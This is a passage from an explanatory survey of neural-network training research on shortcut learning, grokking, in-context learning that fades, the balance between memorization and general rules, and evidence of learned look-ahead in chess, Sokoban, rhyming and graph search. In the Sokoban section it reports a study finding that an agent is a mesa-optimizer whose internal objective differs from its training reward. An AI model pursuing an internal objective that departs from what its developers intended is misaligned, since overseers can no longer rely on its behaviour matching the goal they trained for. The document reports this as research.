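The last row is for a network that has memorized the 50 exceptions by details unique to each photograph and is now 99 percent confident in every correct answer. Further training would teach it little about birds, even though it would fail on a new photograph of a duck on a lawn. Something similar probably happened in Shah and colleagues' experiment with the unreliable simple feature, where the networks scored 98 to nearly 100 percent on the training examples but only about 95 percent on new ones. If the training set has no exceptions, the pressure to learn about the bird weakens as soon as the network becomes confident in answers based on the background.

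The exceptions therefore matter out of proportion to their number. The pressure to learn the intended rule lasts longer when there are more exceptions or when they are harder to memorize.

### Training as an evolutionary game

Li and colleagues treat this competition as an evolutionary game, a model biologists use to study how strategies spread through a population. The players are the training examples. At any time, each example mainly strengthens either the part of the network that detects the intended feature (the "core feature") or the part that detects the shortcut. Its payoff is the reduction in its own error. Strategies with higher payoffs spread, and examples occasionally switch strategies at random.

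The payoffs depend on how far training has already strengthened the core part (*w*₁) and the shortcut part (*w*₂), and on how much the two interfere (*γ*, between 0 and 1):

| | Others push the core feature | Others push the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Example pushes the core feature | 1 + *γw*₂ − *w*₁ | −*γ*(1 + *γw*₂ − *w*₁) |
| Example pushes the shortcut | *γ*(1 − *w*₂ − *γw*₁) | 1 − *w*₂ − *γw*₁ |

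Suppose the network has learned some of the shortcut and none of the core feature, with *w*₁ = 0, *w*₂ = 0.4 and *γ* = 0.5. If all the examples push the core feature, each gets 1.2, compared with 0.6 if all push the shortcut. But an example that pushes the core feature while the others push the shortcut gets −0.6. Pushing the core feature is better only if more than about 57 percent of the examples already do so, which makes the shortcut the safer choice.

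The outcome then depends on how training groups the examples. In full-batch training, every update averages over the whole dataset, so a minority of examples that push the core feature is always outweighed. Li and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the shortcut eventually dominates. Mini-batch training updates the weights after each small, random group. By chance, some groups consist mostly of examples that push the core feature. In those groups, pushing the core feature earns the higher payoff, so the strategy can spread, and under similar assumptions the core feature eventually dominates.

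Their experiments with colored digits partly support this. Smaller batches reduced the networks' reliance on color. Accuracy on new images was also higher with batches of 128 (98.06 percent) than with full batches (97.10 percent), but this is weak evidence because color still predicted the answer in those images.

The proofs assume that the network already has separate parts for the two features, and that each example contains exactly one of each. They also can't be the whole explanation, because most networks train on mini-batches and many still learn shortcuts. Li and colleagues suggest two reasons why this happens. A network can reduce its error by memorizing noise, which shrinks the advantage of the core feature, or it may have learned so much of the shortcut early in training that it can't easily unlearn it.

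### When the simple rule is the general one

A simplicity bias produces a shortcut only when the shortcut is the simpler rule. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, use description length to predict which rule a network will learn. They imagine sending someone the correct answers for *N* training examples by first describing a rule and then correcting its mistakes. The total length of the message is

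*L* + *N* × *h*

where *L* is the number of bits needed to describe the rule and *h* is the average number of bits needed per example to supply what the rule leaves uncertain. With few examples, a short rule gives the shortest message even if it often fails. As examples accumulate, a longer but more accurate rule eventually becomes worthwhile.

For instance, a shortcut that is right 90 percent of the time leaves about 0.47 bits per example to encode. If a perfect rule takes 1,000 more bits to describe than the shortcut, it gives the shorter total message after about 2,100 examples. A shortcut that is right 99 percent of the time leaves only 0.08 bits per example, which raises that threshold to about 12,400 examples.

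Marty and colleagues tested the idea on images of digits with two unreliable clues, a color and a small watermark. Color was easy to learn, but using the watermarks meant memorizing many separate patterns. In one set of experiments, networks trained on little data relied on color, and those trained on more data relied on the digit's shape. In another, networks relied on shape until they had enough data to make learning the watermarks worthwhile. Simplicity bias had kept them from using a complicated rule that would fail elsewhere, but with more data it no longer did.

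Across all the experiments, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976, although the networks switched gradually. The researchers estimated each rule's description length from how quickly networks learned it when no other clue was available. They showed that these learning curves can predict which rule wins when several compete, but not that networks prefer the rule with the shortest program. Some rules, such as parity functions, have short programs but are hard for networks to learn.

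Whether simplicity bias favors general cognition therefore depends on what "simple" means and on the range of tasks. In the ten-by-ten mazes, each stored route takes about 60 bits and the general path-finder takes 4,000. Ignoring the bits needed to tell the mazes apart, stored routes take fewer bits in total for up to 66 mazes, and the path-finder takes fewer for 67 or more. A bias toward short running times would favor stored routes for any number of mazes.

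## When does memorizing displace a general solution during training?

In some experiments, a network memorizes answers first and later replaces them with a general procedure. In others, the general procedure appears early but then fades, and the network relies on stored answers instead, even though the procedure would have solved every training problem.

### Grokking

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small transformers to complete arithmetic tables. One table covered division modulo 97, in which the numbers wrap around after 96, like the hours on a clock. The researchers used half of its 9,312 equations for training and half for testing. Each number appeared as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input indicated that 5 comes after 4.

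The network answered almost all the training equations correctly within 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the test equations hardly rose for the first 100,000 steps but was close to perfect after nearly a million. Power and colleagues called this late improvement grokking. Someone who had stopped training at 50,000 steps would have concluded that the network could only memorize.

The wait for a general solution grows quickly as the training set shrinks. When networks trained on 25 to 30 percent of a table of permutations (ways of reordering five objects), removing 1 percent of the data lengthened the median wait by 40 to 50 percent. For one complicated formula, networks never got beyond memorizing within 100,000 steps, even with 95 percent of the equations. *Omnigrok* (2022) also reports grokking with handwritten digits, film reviews and molecules, but usually in a weaker form.

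### Weight decay as a cost

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, describe grokking as a competition between two circuits, or mechanisms inside the network that each compute an answer. One circuit memorizes the training examples, and the other applies a general rule. Training reduces a total called the loss:

loss = prediction error + *s* × ½‖*θ*‖²

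Here ‖*θ*‖² is the sum of the squares of all the weights, and *s* is the strength of weight decay, the penalty on large weights. The explanation has five steps:

1. The network gives each possible answer a score and converts the scores into probabilities. Raising the right answer's score reduces the prediction error even if that answer is already in first place, so training keeps pushing the weights up.
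2. Weight decay pushes them down. Each circuit grows until the two pressures balance.
3. A circuit is efficient if it produces high scores with small weights. The more efficient circuit therefore ends up stronger.
4. Training finds the memorizing circuit sooner, so the network memorizes first.
5. Once the general circuit has begun to form, training can reduce the loss by strengthening it and weakening the memorizing circuit. The scores stay high while the weights shrink, and accuracy on new examples rises.

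In a simplified simulation, Varma and colleagues changed one factor at a time. When the general circuit was less efficient than the memorizing one, it never grew. When training could find both circuits equally fast, the network generalized without a delay.

A memorizing circuit can be more efficient than a general one when the dataset is small. The memorizing circuit has to store each additional example, while a general rule already covers it. Suppose the general circuit's weights add 100 units to the penalty, and memorizing adds 0.1 units per example. Memorizing 500 examples then adds 50 units, which is less than the general circuit adds, but memorizing 2,000 adds 200. The two are equal at 1,000 examples, the critical dataset size. A stronger penalty would multiply both figures equally, so it would not change the critical size.

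The researchers tested this on addition modulo 113. To isolate memorizing, they trained networks on random answers, which no rule could predict. As the dataset grew, these networks needed larger weights to reach the same scores. Networks that used the general rule did not, although efficiency varied a good deal between training runs.

The theory also predicted an effect that nobody had reported, which Varma and colleagues called "ungrokking". They took networks that had already grokked and continued training them on a small part of the same data, changing nothing else. When that subset was below a certain size, the networks lost their general solution, and test accuracy fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. As predicted, the threshold did not depend on the strength of weight decay.

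Near the critical size, the two circuits can be evenly matched. Of 200 networks trained on 1,500 to 2,050 examples, at least six clearly settled at a middling test accuracy, such as 83 percent. Many others stayed at a middling accuracy for a long time before generalizing fully.

Weight decay resembles the upkeep of neurons in that it applies to every weight, whether or not the current input uses that weight. Upkeep usually counts against flexible cognition in animals, but weight decay can favor the general solution in these networks because one rule replaces thousands of stored answers.

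The account is incomplete because the million-step run on division used no weight decay, so something else must also be able to favor the general circuit. Varma and colleagues suspect that gradient descent itself has a similar bias, which would explain why grokking without weight decay is possible but slower.

### In-context learning can fade

Transformers can learn from examples in their input while their weights stay fixed, much as some of the bandit-playing networks learned within a lifetime. For instance, a language model given a few made-up words and their translations can use them in its next answer. Researchers call this in-context learning. Transformers can instead store the answers in their weights during training.

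Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, designed a task that a network could solve in two ways. Each input showed eight images of handwritten characters with their labels, followed by a ninth image for the network to label. Three of the eight showed the same character as the ninth, so the network could copy their label. Each of the 1,600 characters also kept the same label throughout training, so the network could instead memorize the labels and ignore the examples.

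The researchers tested which method a network used by giving it two characters with newly assigned labels, 0 and 1, so memorized labels were useless. In-context learning appeared early, reached a peak and then declined, while the training loss kept falling. An earlier study used the same settings but stopped after 500,000 steps, before the decline began. Singh and colleagues ran most of their experiments for 50 million steps.

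This is the reverse of grokking. Again, developers who watched only the training loss would have missed the change.

Singh and colleagues suggest that training abandons in-context learning, even though it works, because a transformer's comparison between the new image and the earlier ones is always slightly imprecise. The transformer can pick the right label every time and still be a little less confident than it would be with a stored answer, so memorizing can still reduce the loss slightly. They have not tested this idea, but they do have evidence that the two methods compete for space inside the network. Widening the channel that carries information between layers made in-context learning stronger and slowed its decline. When the researchers trained networks on data that allowed only one method, the extra width consistently helped memorizing but not in-context learning. The benefit in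 the original task therefore probably came from reduced competition.

Weight decay stopped the decline in in-context learning, at least for as long as the researchers trained the networks. Varma and colleagues think their theory explains this, because a single copying procedure needs smaller weights than storing thousands of labels does. But the networks that kept their in-context learning stored few labels or none. Networks trained with too much weight decay lost in-context learning as well.

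The training data also affected this decline. Two training sets each contained 256,000 images, but one had 12,800 characters with 20 images each and the other had 1,600 characters with 160 images each. In-context learning was stronger and faded more slowly with more characters. Making some characters much more common than others also delayed the decline, although an extreme imbalance prevented in-context learning from appearing. Natural language has a very large vocabulary in which most words are rare. Singh and colleagues did not test large language models, but they suggest that this may be why nobody had reported such a decline in them.

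### How many tasks it takes

Task diversity is the number of different situations or tasks to which a selection process exposes a system. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, varied it directly. Each of their tasks had a hidden list of eight numbers, **w**. The network saw up to 16 examples, each consisting of an input **x** (another eight numbers) and an output

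*y* = **w** · **x** + noise

and had to predict the output for the next input. The researchers drew a fixed set of *M* hidden lists and used only those in training.

Two strategies are each the best possible for a different purpose. The first remembers all *M* lists, and estimates **w** as an average of them in which each list **w**ᵢ has a weight proportional to

exp(−Σ(*y*ⱼ − **w**ᵢ · **x**ⱼ)² / 2*σ*²)

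where the sum covers the examples so far and *σ*² is the variance of the noise. Lists that fit the examples well dominate the average. This strategy gives the lowest possible error on the training tasks. The second strategy is ridge regression, a standard statistical method that works out **w** from the examples alone:

**ŵ** = (*X*ᵀ*X* + *σ*²*I*)⁻¹*X*ᵀ**y**

Here *X* and **y** contain the inputs and outputs seen so far, and *I* is the identity matrix. It is the best strategy when any list might come up.

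With up to about 64 tasks, the networks behaved as if they were remembering the lists, and they did badly on new tasks. With more tasks, they moved toward ridge regression. Below a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, giving the network more examples of each task moved it toward remembering the lists. Above the threshold, the same change moved it toward ridge regression, the more general solution, even though the number of tasks was still finite and remembering the lists would have scored better in training.

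Weight decay lowered the threshold, while adding layers or widening them raised it. Bai and Huang (2026) note in *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* that theorists have since derived a similar transition for simplified one-layer transformers, in which enough task diversity triggers in-context learning.

### Trading loss against complexity

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, set out to explain both the threshold and the fading with a single equation. They define two ideal strategies for any family of tasks. The memorizing predictor assumes that the current task is one of those in the training set. The generalizing predictor assumes that it could be any task from the wider distribution that the training tasks came from. They compared transformers with these predictors in three settings:

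- **Balls and urns.** Each task is an urn with its own mixture of ball types. The network sees a series of draws and predicts the next one.
- **Linear regression.** This is essentially the task that Raventós and colleagues used.
- **Classification.** The network sees a series of items labeled 0 or 1, then a distorted copy of one of them, which it has to label. The memorizing predictor compares the copy with every item from training, while the generalizing predictor compares it only with the items in the current series.

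Suppose every ball is red or blue, and the network trained on only two urns, one 20 percent red and the other 80 percent red. It then predicts draws from a new urn that is 40 percent red, and 40 of the first 100 balls are red. The generalizing predictor adds one imaginary ball of each color to the count and gives red a probability of 41/102, or about 40 percent. The memorizing predictor puts almost all its weight on the first training urn and gives 20 percent, an error that more draws would not correct. On the two training urns, however, the memorizing predictor is more accurate, especially after only a few draws.

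With few tasks, the transformers soon resembled the memorizing predictor. With an intermediate number, they resembled the generalizing predictor at first and the memorizing one later. With many tasks, they still resembled the generalizing predictor when training ended.

To explain this pattern, Wurgaft and colleagues treat training as the gradual weighing of evidence between two hypotheses. The network's prediction is an average of the two predictors, and the weight on each one is its probability given the training so far. The log-odds of the memorizing predictor against the generalizing one are

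*η*(*N*, *D*) = *γN*^(1−*α*) Δ*L*(*D*) − Δ*K*(*D*)^*β*

where *N* is the amount of training and *D* is the number of tasks. The first term is the evidence from the data. Δ*L* is the generalizing predictor's average loss on the training tasks minus the memorizing predictor's, so it is positive when memorizing fits better. The exponent 1 − *α* is there because networks learn less from each example than an ideal learner would, and evidence accumulates more slowly than training.

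The second term expresses a simplicity bias. It is shorthand for

Δ*K*(*D*)^*β* = ln 2 × (*K*_M(*D*)^*β* − *K*_G(*D*)^*β*)

where *K*_M and *K*_G are the description lengths of the memorizing and generalizing predictors. The researchers estimated each one by compressing the predictor's code together with any data it needs, such as the list of training urns. That list grows with the number of tasks, so the memorizing predictor becomes more complex while the generalizing one stays the same. The probability of the memorizing predictor is then 1/(1 + *e*^(−*η*)).

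For a numerical example, suppose *γ* = 1, *α* = 0.5, the loss difference is 0.05 and the complexity term is 10. These figures are illustrative, not estimates from the experiments. The loss term is then 0.05 × √*N*:

| Training (*N*) | Loss term | Complexity term | Log-odds (*η*) | Weight on memorizing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 2.5 | 10 | −7.5 | 0.06% |
| 10,000 | 5 | 10 | −5 | 0.7% |
| 40,000 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 50% |
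| 90,000 | 15 | 10 | +5 | 99.3% |

The data favor memorizing by the same margin per example throughout. Early in training, that evidence is too small to outweigh the greater complexity of memorizing, so the network generalizes. The sign changes at

*N*\* = [Δ*K*(*D*)^*β* / (*γ*Δ*L*(*D*))]^(1/(1−*α*))

which here is (10/0.05)², or 40,000. Wurgaft and colleagues call this the time to transience.

More tasks delay the change in two ways. The memorizing predictor has more to store, and its advantage in loss shrinks because a larger sample of tasks looks more like the whole distribution. Suppose that doubling the number of tasks raises the complexity term from 10 to 16 and lowers the loss difference from 0.05 to 0.04. *N*\* then rises from (10/0.05)², or 40,000, to (16/0.04)², or 160,000, so the change takes four times as long to arrive. If the loss difference falls almost to zero, *N*\* becomes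 too large for any realistic amount of training to reach.

The urn experiments confirmed that the time to transience grows faster than linearly with the number of tasks. To look for the shift to memorizing, the researchers had to train for 2 million steps with 256 tasks and 10 million with 512, compared with 100,000 for smaller numbers of tasks. In those two runs, the networks moved toward memorizing more slowly than the equation predicted.

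The equation closely reproduced the transformers' behavior with only three adjustable numbers (*α*, *β* and *γ*) for each experimental setting. In each setting, the correlation between the predicted weight on memorizing and the networks' measured position between the two predictors was 0.98 or 0.99. The researchers fitted the numbers to 80 percent of the combinations of training time and task diversity, and the predictions also held for the remaining 20 percent.

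The equation's weakest part is its measure of complexity, because the size of a compressed Python file may be a poor guide to how hard a function is for a transformer to implement. In three of the classification experiments, the researchers had to multiply the size of the generalizing predictor's code by five to get a good fit. The equation also doesn't cover the first part of training, when the network resembles neither predictor.

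Wurgaft and colleagues dispute the claim that networks above the diversity threshold keep moving toward the general solution. In their regression experiments with many tasks, the networks approached both the general and memorizing predictors as training continued, but the memorizing one faster. Networks above the threshold might therefore still be moving toward memorizing, but too slowly for the switch to be seen. This is an extrapolation, because those networks had not switched to memorizing by the end of training.

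### Why the order differs

The equation cannot describe grokking, in which a network memorizes first and generalizes later. If memorizing has the lower loss, *η* only rises during training, so under the equation a network can move from generalizing to memorizing but never back. In grokking, the general rule can fit the training examples as well as memorizing does, so weight decay can decide the long-run outcome, and memorizing comes first only because training finds it faster. In the urn and regression tasks, memorizing fits the training data better, and with enough training the better fit outweighs the complexity of memorizing.

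Whether a general solution lasts therefore depends on whether it leaves avoidable error on the training set. A rule that is right in every case can survive indefinitely if something also penalizes memorizing. If training keeps repeating the same few tasks, answers tailored to those tasks can displace a method that works fairly well on every task, because they will score better.

The effect of a network's size is less clear. Wurgaft and colleagues found that widening the layers between a transformer's attention steps led to more memorizing, which they modeled as a weaker penalty on complexity. Raventós and colleagues also found more memorizing in larger networks. But in the experiments on handwritten characters, a wider channel between layers preserved in-context learning. The results may differ because extra width can either add storage, which favors memorizing, or relieve crowding, which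 lets both methods survive. The tasks also differed, so the findings may not conflict.

### Keeping both the rule and the exceptions

Many real tasks need both a general rule and memorization. In English, a rule turns "jump" into "jumped", but a speaker has to memorize "went". Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, analyze a mathematical version of this problem. A fixed rule determines most of the labels in a training set, and the rest are random. The model has to apply the rule to new cases and also recall the random labels.

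A simple linear model can't both learn the rule and memorize the random labels. If it learned the rule perfectly, it would get half the random labels wrong, because those labels don't depend on the rule. Models with many more adjustable parameters can use some of their capacity for the rule and the rest for the random labels. In one case with 10 percent random labels, such a model recalled nearly all of them and still applied the rule well. The penalty on large weights controlled the balance, and the penalty strength that gave the best accuracy on new cases could make recall worse. In experiments with photographs, the trade-off was much smaller for deeper networks that learned their own features.

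Du, Mondorf and colleagues looked inside small transformers that had learned both a general solution and memorized answers in *Reason to Rote* (2025). They trained a network to add four-digit numbers, but gave it wrong answers for 5 percent of the training problems, such as 3012 + 2473 = 7143 (the correct sum is 5485). By step 4,000, the network was giving the first digit of the correct sum for almost all the corrupted problems, although it had never seen those sums. It began to memorize the wrong answers only after step 5,000.

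After memorizing the wrong answers, the network still used its general method to add the numbers, then overrode the result. The researchers decoded the activity in each of its four layers. At the third layer, they could read the correct first digit in about half of the corrupted problems and the memorized one in only about 10 percent. The memorized digit almost completely replaced the correct one only at the last layer.

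In a second task, memorizing depended on the general method. The questions had two steps, such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?", and some had wrong answers in training. When Du and colleagues erased the mentor's identity from the network's internal activity, the network also became worse at recalling the wrong answers it had memorized, even though it could have memorized them without working out who the mentor was.

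These networks memorized the wrong answers while keeping the general solution. The general rule still handled the other 95 percent of the problems, so training favored keeping it. The researchers got similar results when 2 or 10 percent of the answers were wrong, but they note that generalization would eventually collapse if that share grew large enough.

### When more data slows generalization

The critical dataset size determines which solution a network ends up with, not how soon it gets there. In *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization*, Lee and No (2026) trained small transformers on a standard method for aligning DNA sequences. Given two strings of five letters, the network had to produce a six-by-six table of scores, in which most entries depend on three of their neighbors. It generalized to new strings in the fewest steps when the training set was of intermediate size. Larger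 sets also led to generalization, but more slowly. This slowdown did not appear in three-digit multiplication.

The researchers attached four random binary digits to each table to see how much of the training was memorization. With large training sets, the network learned the 36-entry tables before the four random digits, which suggests that even a partly learned rule helped it fit the training examples. Memorizing the digits took longer as the dataset grew.

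So and colleagues then looked for the cause in simpler tasks, where each cell in a row is on or off and changes according to its own state and those of its two neighbors. Under one of these rules, called Rule 90, a cell switches on if exactly one of its neighbors is on. Neither neighbor alone predicts the result, so the rule offers no partial pattern to start from. In a small random sample, however, one neighbor may happen to match the result slightly more often than not, and this bias weakens as the sample grows. When the researchers deliberately added such biases to the training data, networks learned the full rule faster, even though the test data had no such bias. A partly reliable shortcut can therefore help a network learn the general rule.

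## Do trained networks search, or do they combine heuristics?

A network that plays chess well might compare possible futures before it moves, or it might apply thousands of stored rules that usually lead to the same move. Researchers have tried to tell these apart using three grades of evidence.

Behavior is the weakest evidence of whether a network searches or combines heuristics. A network that solves a hard puzzle may have looked ahead or recognized a familiar pattern, unless the experimenter designed the puzzle so that no pattern would help.

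Researchers can also record a network's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer, and train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict later outputs from them. A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about those outputs, but not that the network uses it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that only outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict its outputs far in advance, although the task requires no planning.

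The strongest evidence comes from interventions, in which researchers change a network's activations and check whether the output changes as their explanation predicts. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) uses this test to study rhyming in language models. It counts a location in the network as a "causally active planning site" only if inserting activations there from a run aimed at a different rhyme redirects the model toward that rhyme.

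### Arithmetic from many narrow rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) present some of the best evidence for heuristics in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*. They studied how four language models answer short problems such as "226 − 68 =". To find which parts of a model mattered, they used activation patching, which means replacing one part's activations with those from a different problem, such as 21 + 17, and measuring how much the answer changes. In Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons in each later layer, or 1.5 percent of that layer's neurons, were enough to compute the answers.

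Most of these neurons followed a narrow rule. One responded to subtraction problems with results between 150 and 180, and slightly raised the scores of the numbers in that range. Others responded when one of the numbers in the problem was even or fell within a certain range. No single rule of this kind can find the answer, but several together can. For example, if the correct answer is 158, one neuron might favor results from 150 to 180, another results ending in 8, and a third results from 155 to 165. Only 158 gets support from all three.

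Nikankin and colleagues matched 91 percent of the most important neurons to a recognizable rule. When they switched off all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on the problems it covered fell by an average of 29 points from about 95 percent, and it fell less on other problems. They also examined Pythia-6.9B, whose developers published snapshots from its training. At every stage they tested, switching off 25 neurons per layer that matched a problem's rules brought accuracy close to zero. The model's arithmetic had therefore depended mainly on these rules since it first became good at it, and the rules had not replaced an earlier general method.

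Other networks, including some of the small ones that grok, do learn general methods for arithmetic. The language models may have relied on narrow rules partly because of how they represent numbers. Llama3-8B represents every number up to 1,000 as a single symbol, so it can't add digit by digit. Nikankin and colleagues note that models that represent each digit separately might work differently.

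### Look-ahead in a chess network

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer on the evaluations of Stockfish, a conventional chess engine that searches many moves ahead. The resulting amortized policy had no search program attached, but it reached grandmaster strength, according to *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024). Good play is only behavioral evidence, however, and the network could have learned to look ahead internally.

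Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) tested this possibility in a similar network in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. They studied the network from the chess engine Leela Chess Zero without the tree search that the engine combines it with. The network has 15 layers. It represents each of the 64 squares separately, so the researchers could alter what it had computed about one square.

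In one chess puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, where Black has to capture it with a pawn. White then gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. A network that looked ahead would need to represent something about h4 before choosing the knight move, even though the knight doesn't go there.

The researchers ran the network on a slightly altered board, then copied the activations for one square into a run on the original board. In layer 10, copying the activations for the square of White's *second* move had an average effect equivalent to reducing the probability of the right first move from 50 to 13 percent. Apart from the first move's square and the altered square, the most influential other square had an effect equivalent to a fall from 50 to about 37 percent.

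They also found that one attention head, a part of the transformer that passes information between positions in its input, often passed information from the square of White's second move back to the square of the first. The researchers set the strength of that connection to zero, changing one of about 1.5 million such values in the network. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, this did at least as much damage as a fall from 50 to 18 percent in the probability the network gave the correct move. A probe could also predict White's second move with 92 percent accuracy, compared with 15 percent for a probe on an untrained copy of the network.

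The study therefore provides evidence from both probes and interventions, but only for some positions. Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker network did not, because those were the most likely to involve look-ahead. They also examined only one line of play in each puzzle, while search in the narrow sense requires comparing several.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, looked for such comparisons in 609 puzzles that had an alternative line of play. Interfering with the squares involved in one line often made the network choose the other, which suggests that it had evaluated both. Cruz also found traces of moves as far ahead as the seventh half-move (a move by one player), although the probe used to detect them had low accuracy at that distance. The mechanism varied with the position. The attention head that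 Jenner and colleagues identified mattered most when the opponent captured the piece that had just moved. Leela's look-ahead may therefore consist of several specialized mechanisms.

### Plans in a box-pushing game

The most detailed evidence of learned search comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a walled grid. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make the level unsolvable. Several teams have studied the same kind of network, which runs its three layers three times before each move. Its training was model-free, meaning it learned from rewards without a built-in simulator for testing moves in advance.

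Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. The predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew from both ends, and when one was blocked, the network replaced it. When the researchers made the agent wait for five moves at the start of a level, the decoded plan predicted the agent's later actions more accurately.

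They then built levels with a short route and a long one, and changed the agent's plans by altering its activations to mark the short route as unused and the long route as the one to take. The agent walked the long way in 90 to 99 percent of attempts, depending on the layer they altered, and pushed a box the long way in 56 to 81 percent. Random changes of similar size made it take the long way in only 4 to 34 percent.

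Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found a plan inside the network that predicted the agent's actions about 50 steps in advance. The agent also sometimes paced in circles at the start of a level, a behavior that training had encouraged and that gave the network more time to compute before it pushed a box.

A later paper, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), explains much of the planning procedure from the network's weights. Certain groups of activations, one or more for each direction, mark the squares where a box or the agent will move in that direction. The network builds a route in four steps:

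1. Weights that respond to boxes and targets start short path segments next to them.
2. Other weights extend each segment, going straight where possible and turning where not.
3. Obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a blocked segment and erase it, so another route can emerge.
4. Where two routes conflict, the one with stronger activations suppresses the other.

Interventions support this account. Erasing the contents of the 59 channels that the researchers call path channels lowered the network's solve rate by 57.6 percent, while erasing those of the other 37 lowered it by only 10.5 percent. When the researchers multiplied the path-extending weights by 1.4, the network, which had trained on 10-by-10 boards, solved a 40-by-40 level.

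Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a mesa-optimizer and point out that its internal objective differs slightly from the training reward. The reward subtracts 0.1 for every step, but the values on the paths don't measure length. The network usually takes the shorter route only because that route connects box and target first. Its search is also specialized. It proposes routes, weighs them and keeps one, but handles only movement on a grid, whereas general-purpose search could take in a different kind of problem.

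### Choosing a word in advance

Language models sometimes plan ahead too, usually for a single word. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". According to Hanna and Ameisen, the model represented the rhyming word in advance, and altering that representation changed both the rhyme and the words leading up to it.

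Hanna and Ameisen argue that a model is planning only if its representation of a future word both causes it to produce that word and shapes the words that come before. They tested Qwen-3 models of different sizes on prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model should write "an" only if it is going to write "accountant". The smallest model always wrote "a", while the 14-billion-parameter model correctly wrote "an" more than 80 percent of the time. Switching off the features that represented "accountant" made "an" less likely, and strengthening them fivefold made it more likely in cases where a model had failed.

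The same models planned less in verse. The larger ones completed a rhyming couplet more than half the time and often identified a rhyme early, but they rarely adjusted the rest of the line to prepare for it. *What's the plan?* (2026), however, reports implicit planning in 23 open-weight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, also based on interventions. The disagreement may come from the choice of models or from how strictly each study tested the words before the rhyme. Either way, picking a rhyme early is much simpler than comparing routes through a Sokoban level.

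### How far one pass can reach

A transformer produces each token in one pass through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many sequential steps it can carry out in that pass. But it can follow a path with more steps than it has layers. Suppose a model has to determine whether A leads to Z in a network of one-way streets. If one layer records which junctions each junction leads to directly, the next layer can combine these records to find every junction within two streets. The layer after that can combine the two-street records to find every junction within four, and the distance keeps doubling with each layer.

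In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to find paths through graphs, which are sets of points joined by links. They changed the attention values one at a time to see which affected the answer, then reconstructed the computation. The trained models computed a set of reachable points for every point in the graph at once, merging these sets from layer to layer.

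Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, proved an exact limit for a simplified transformer. With *L* layers, it can determine whether two points are connected in any graph where the shortest route between connected points has at most 3^*L* links. Two layers can handle 9 links and three can handle 27. At one link more than the limit, there is always some graph on which the model fails, provided its weights aren't negative. Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, studied models that write out a search and found that the distance such a model can check before each move also grows exponentially. With *k* layers (three or more), it can be

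1 + 2^(*k*−3)

links, or 5 links with five layers and 129 with ten.

In practice, language models fall far short of such limits. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, used star-shaped graphs with several equally long branches leading out from a center. The model received a scrambled list of links and the name of the point at the end of one branch, and had to name the first point on that branch. The branches look the same from the center, so the model has to trace the whole route to do better than guessing, which makes its accuracy unusually good evidence of whether it did.

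A small transformer trained from scratch could learn to trace three steps. GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B traced five after extra training on the task, and GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, traced seven after seeing a few examples, with its written reasoning turned off. These figures come from a lenient test, in which a model passed if it did detectably better than chance for at least one number of branches.

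Large models trained on six-, seven- or eight-step problems never did better than guessing. They didn't lack the capacity, because models trained on five-step problems learned a method that also worked on problems of up to eight steps. Xu and colleagues gave the models no credit for tracing part of the route, so training had to find the whole procedure at once. The good network in Hinton and Nowlan's simulation was hard to find for the same reason.

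Mixing easier problems into training can help. Saparov and colleagues trained a six-layer transformer on a mixture of short and long searches, and it became nearly perfect at both. The same design did badly on longer searches when they trained it on ordinary random graphs, where the goal was usually one or two steps away. Even with the mixture, training failed more often as the graphs grew. On graphs of up to 31 points, larger models didn't learn the task more reliably than smaller ones. All of these transformers were small, and Saparov and colleagues leave open whether much larger ones would do better.

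Problems that are too hard can also push a network toward a heuristic. Ye and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on random graphs with 20 points. The transformers predicted almost perfectly which points were connected in new graphs of the same kind, but failed on nearly every graph made of two separate chains of ten points. Two layers should be able to handle those chains, since the longest route in them has nine links.

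According to the theory, this happened because some routes in the training graphs were too long for the model to trace. On those graphs, a model could still improve its score by guessing that two points are connected if both have many links. When Ye and colleagues removed the graphs with these routes from the training data, the transformers learned the exact method. A task that requires search therefore doesn't always select for it, because a heuristic may be the best method training can find when the network can't perform the search.

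### Search in written reasoning

Writing out intermediate steps largely removes the depth limit. A language model runs all its layers for each token, and every token it writes is added to the input for the next run. A model with 50 layers that writes 1,000 tokens can therefore run up to 50,000 layers in sequence. The text also serves as a memory.

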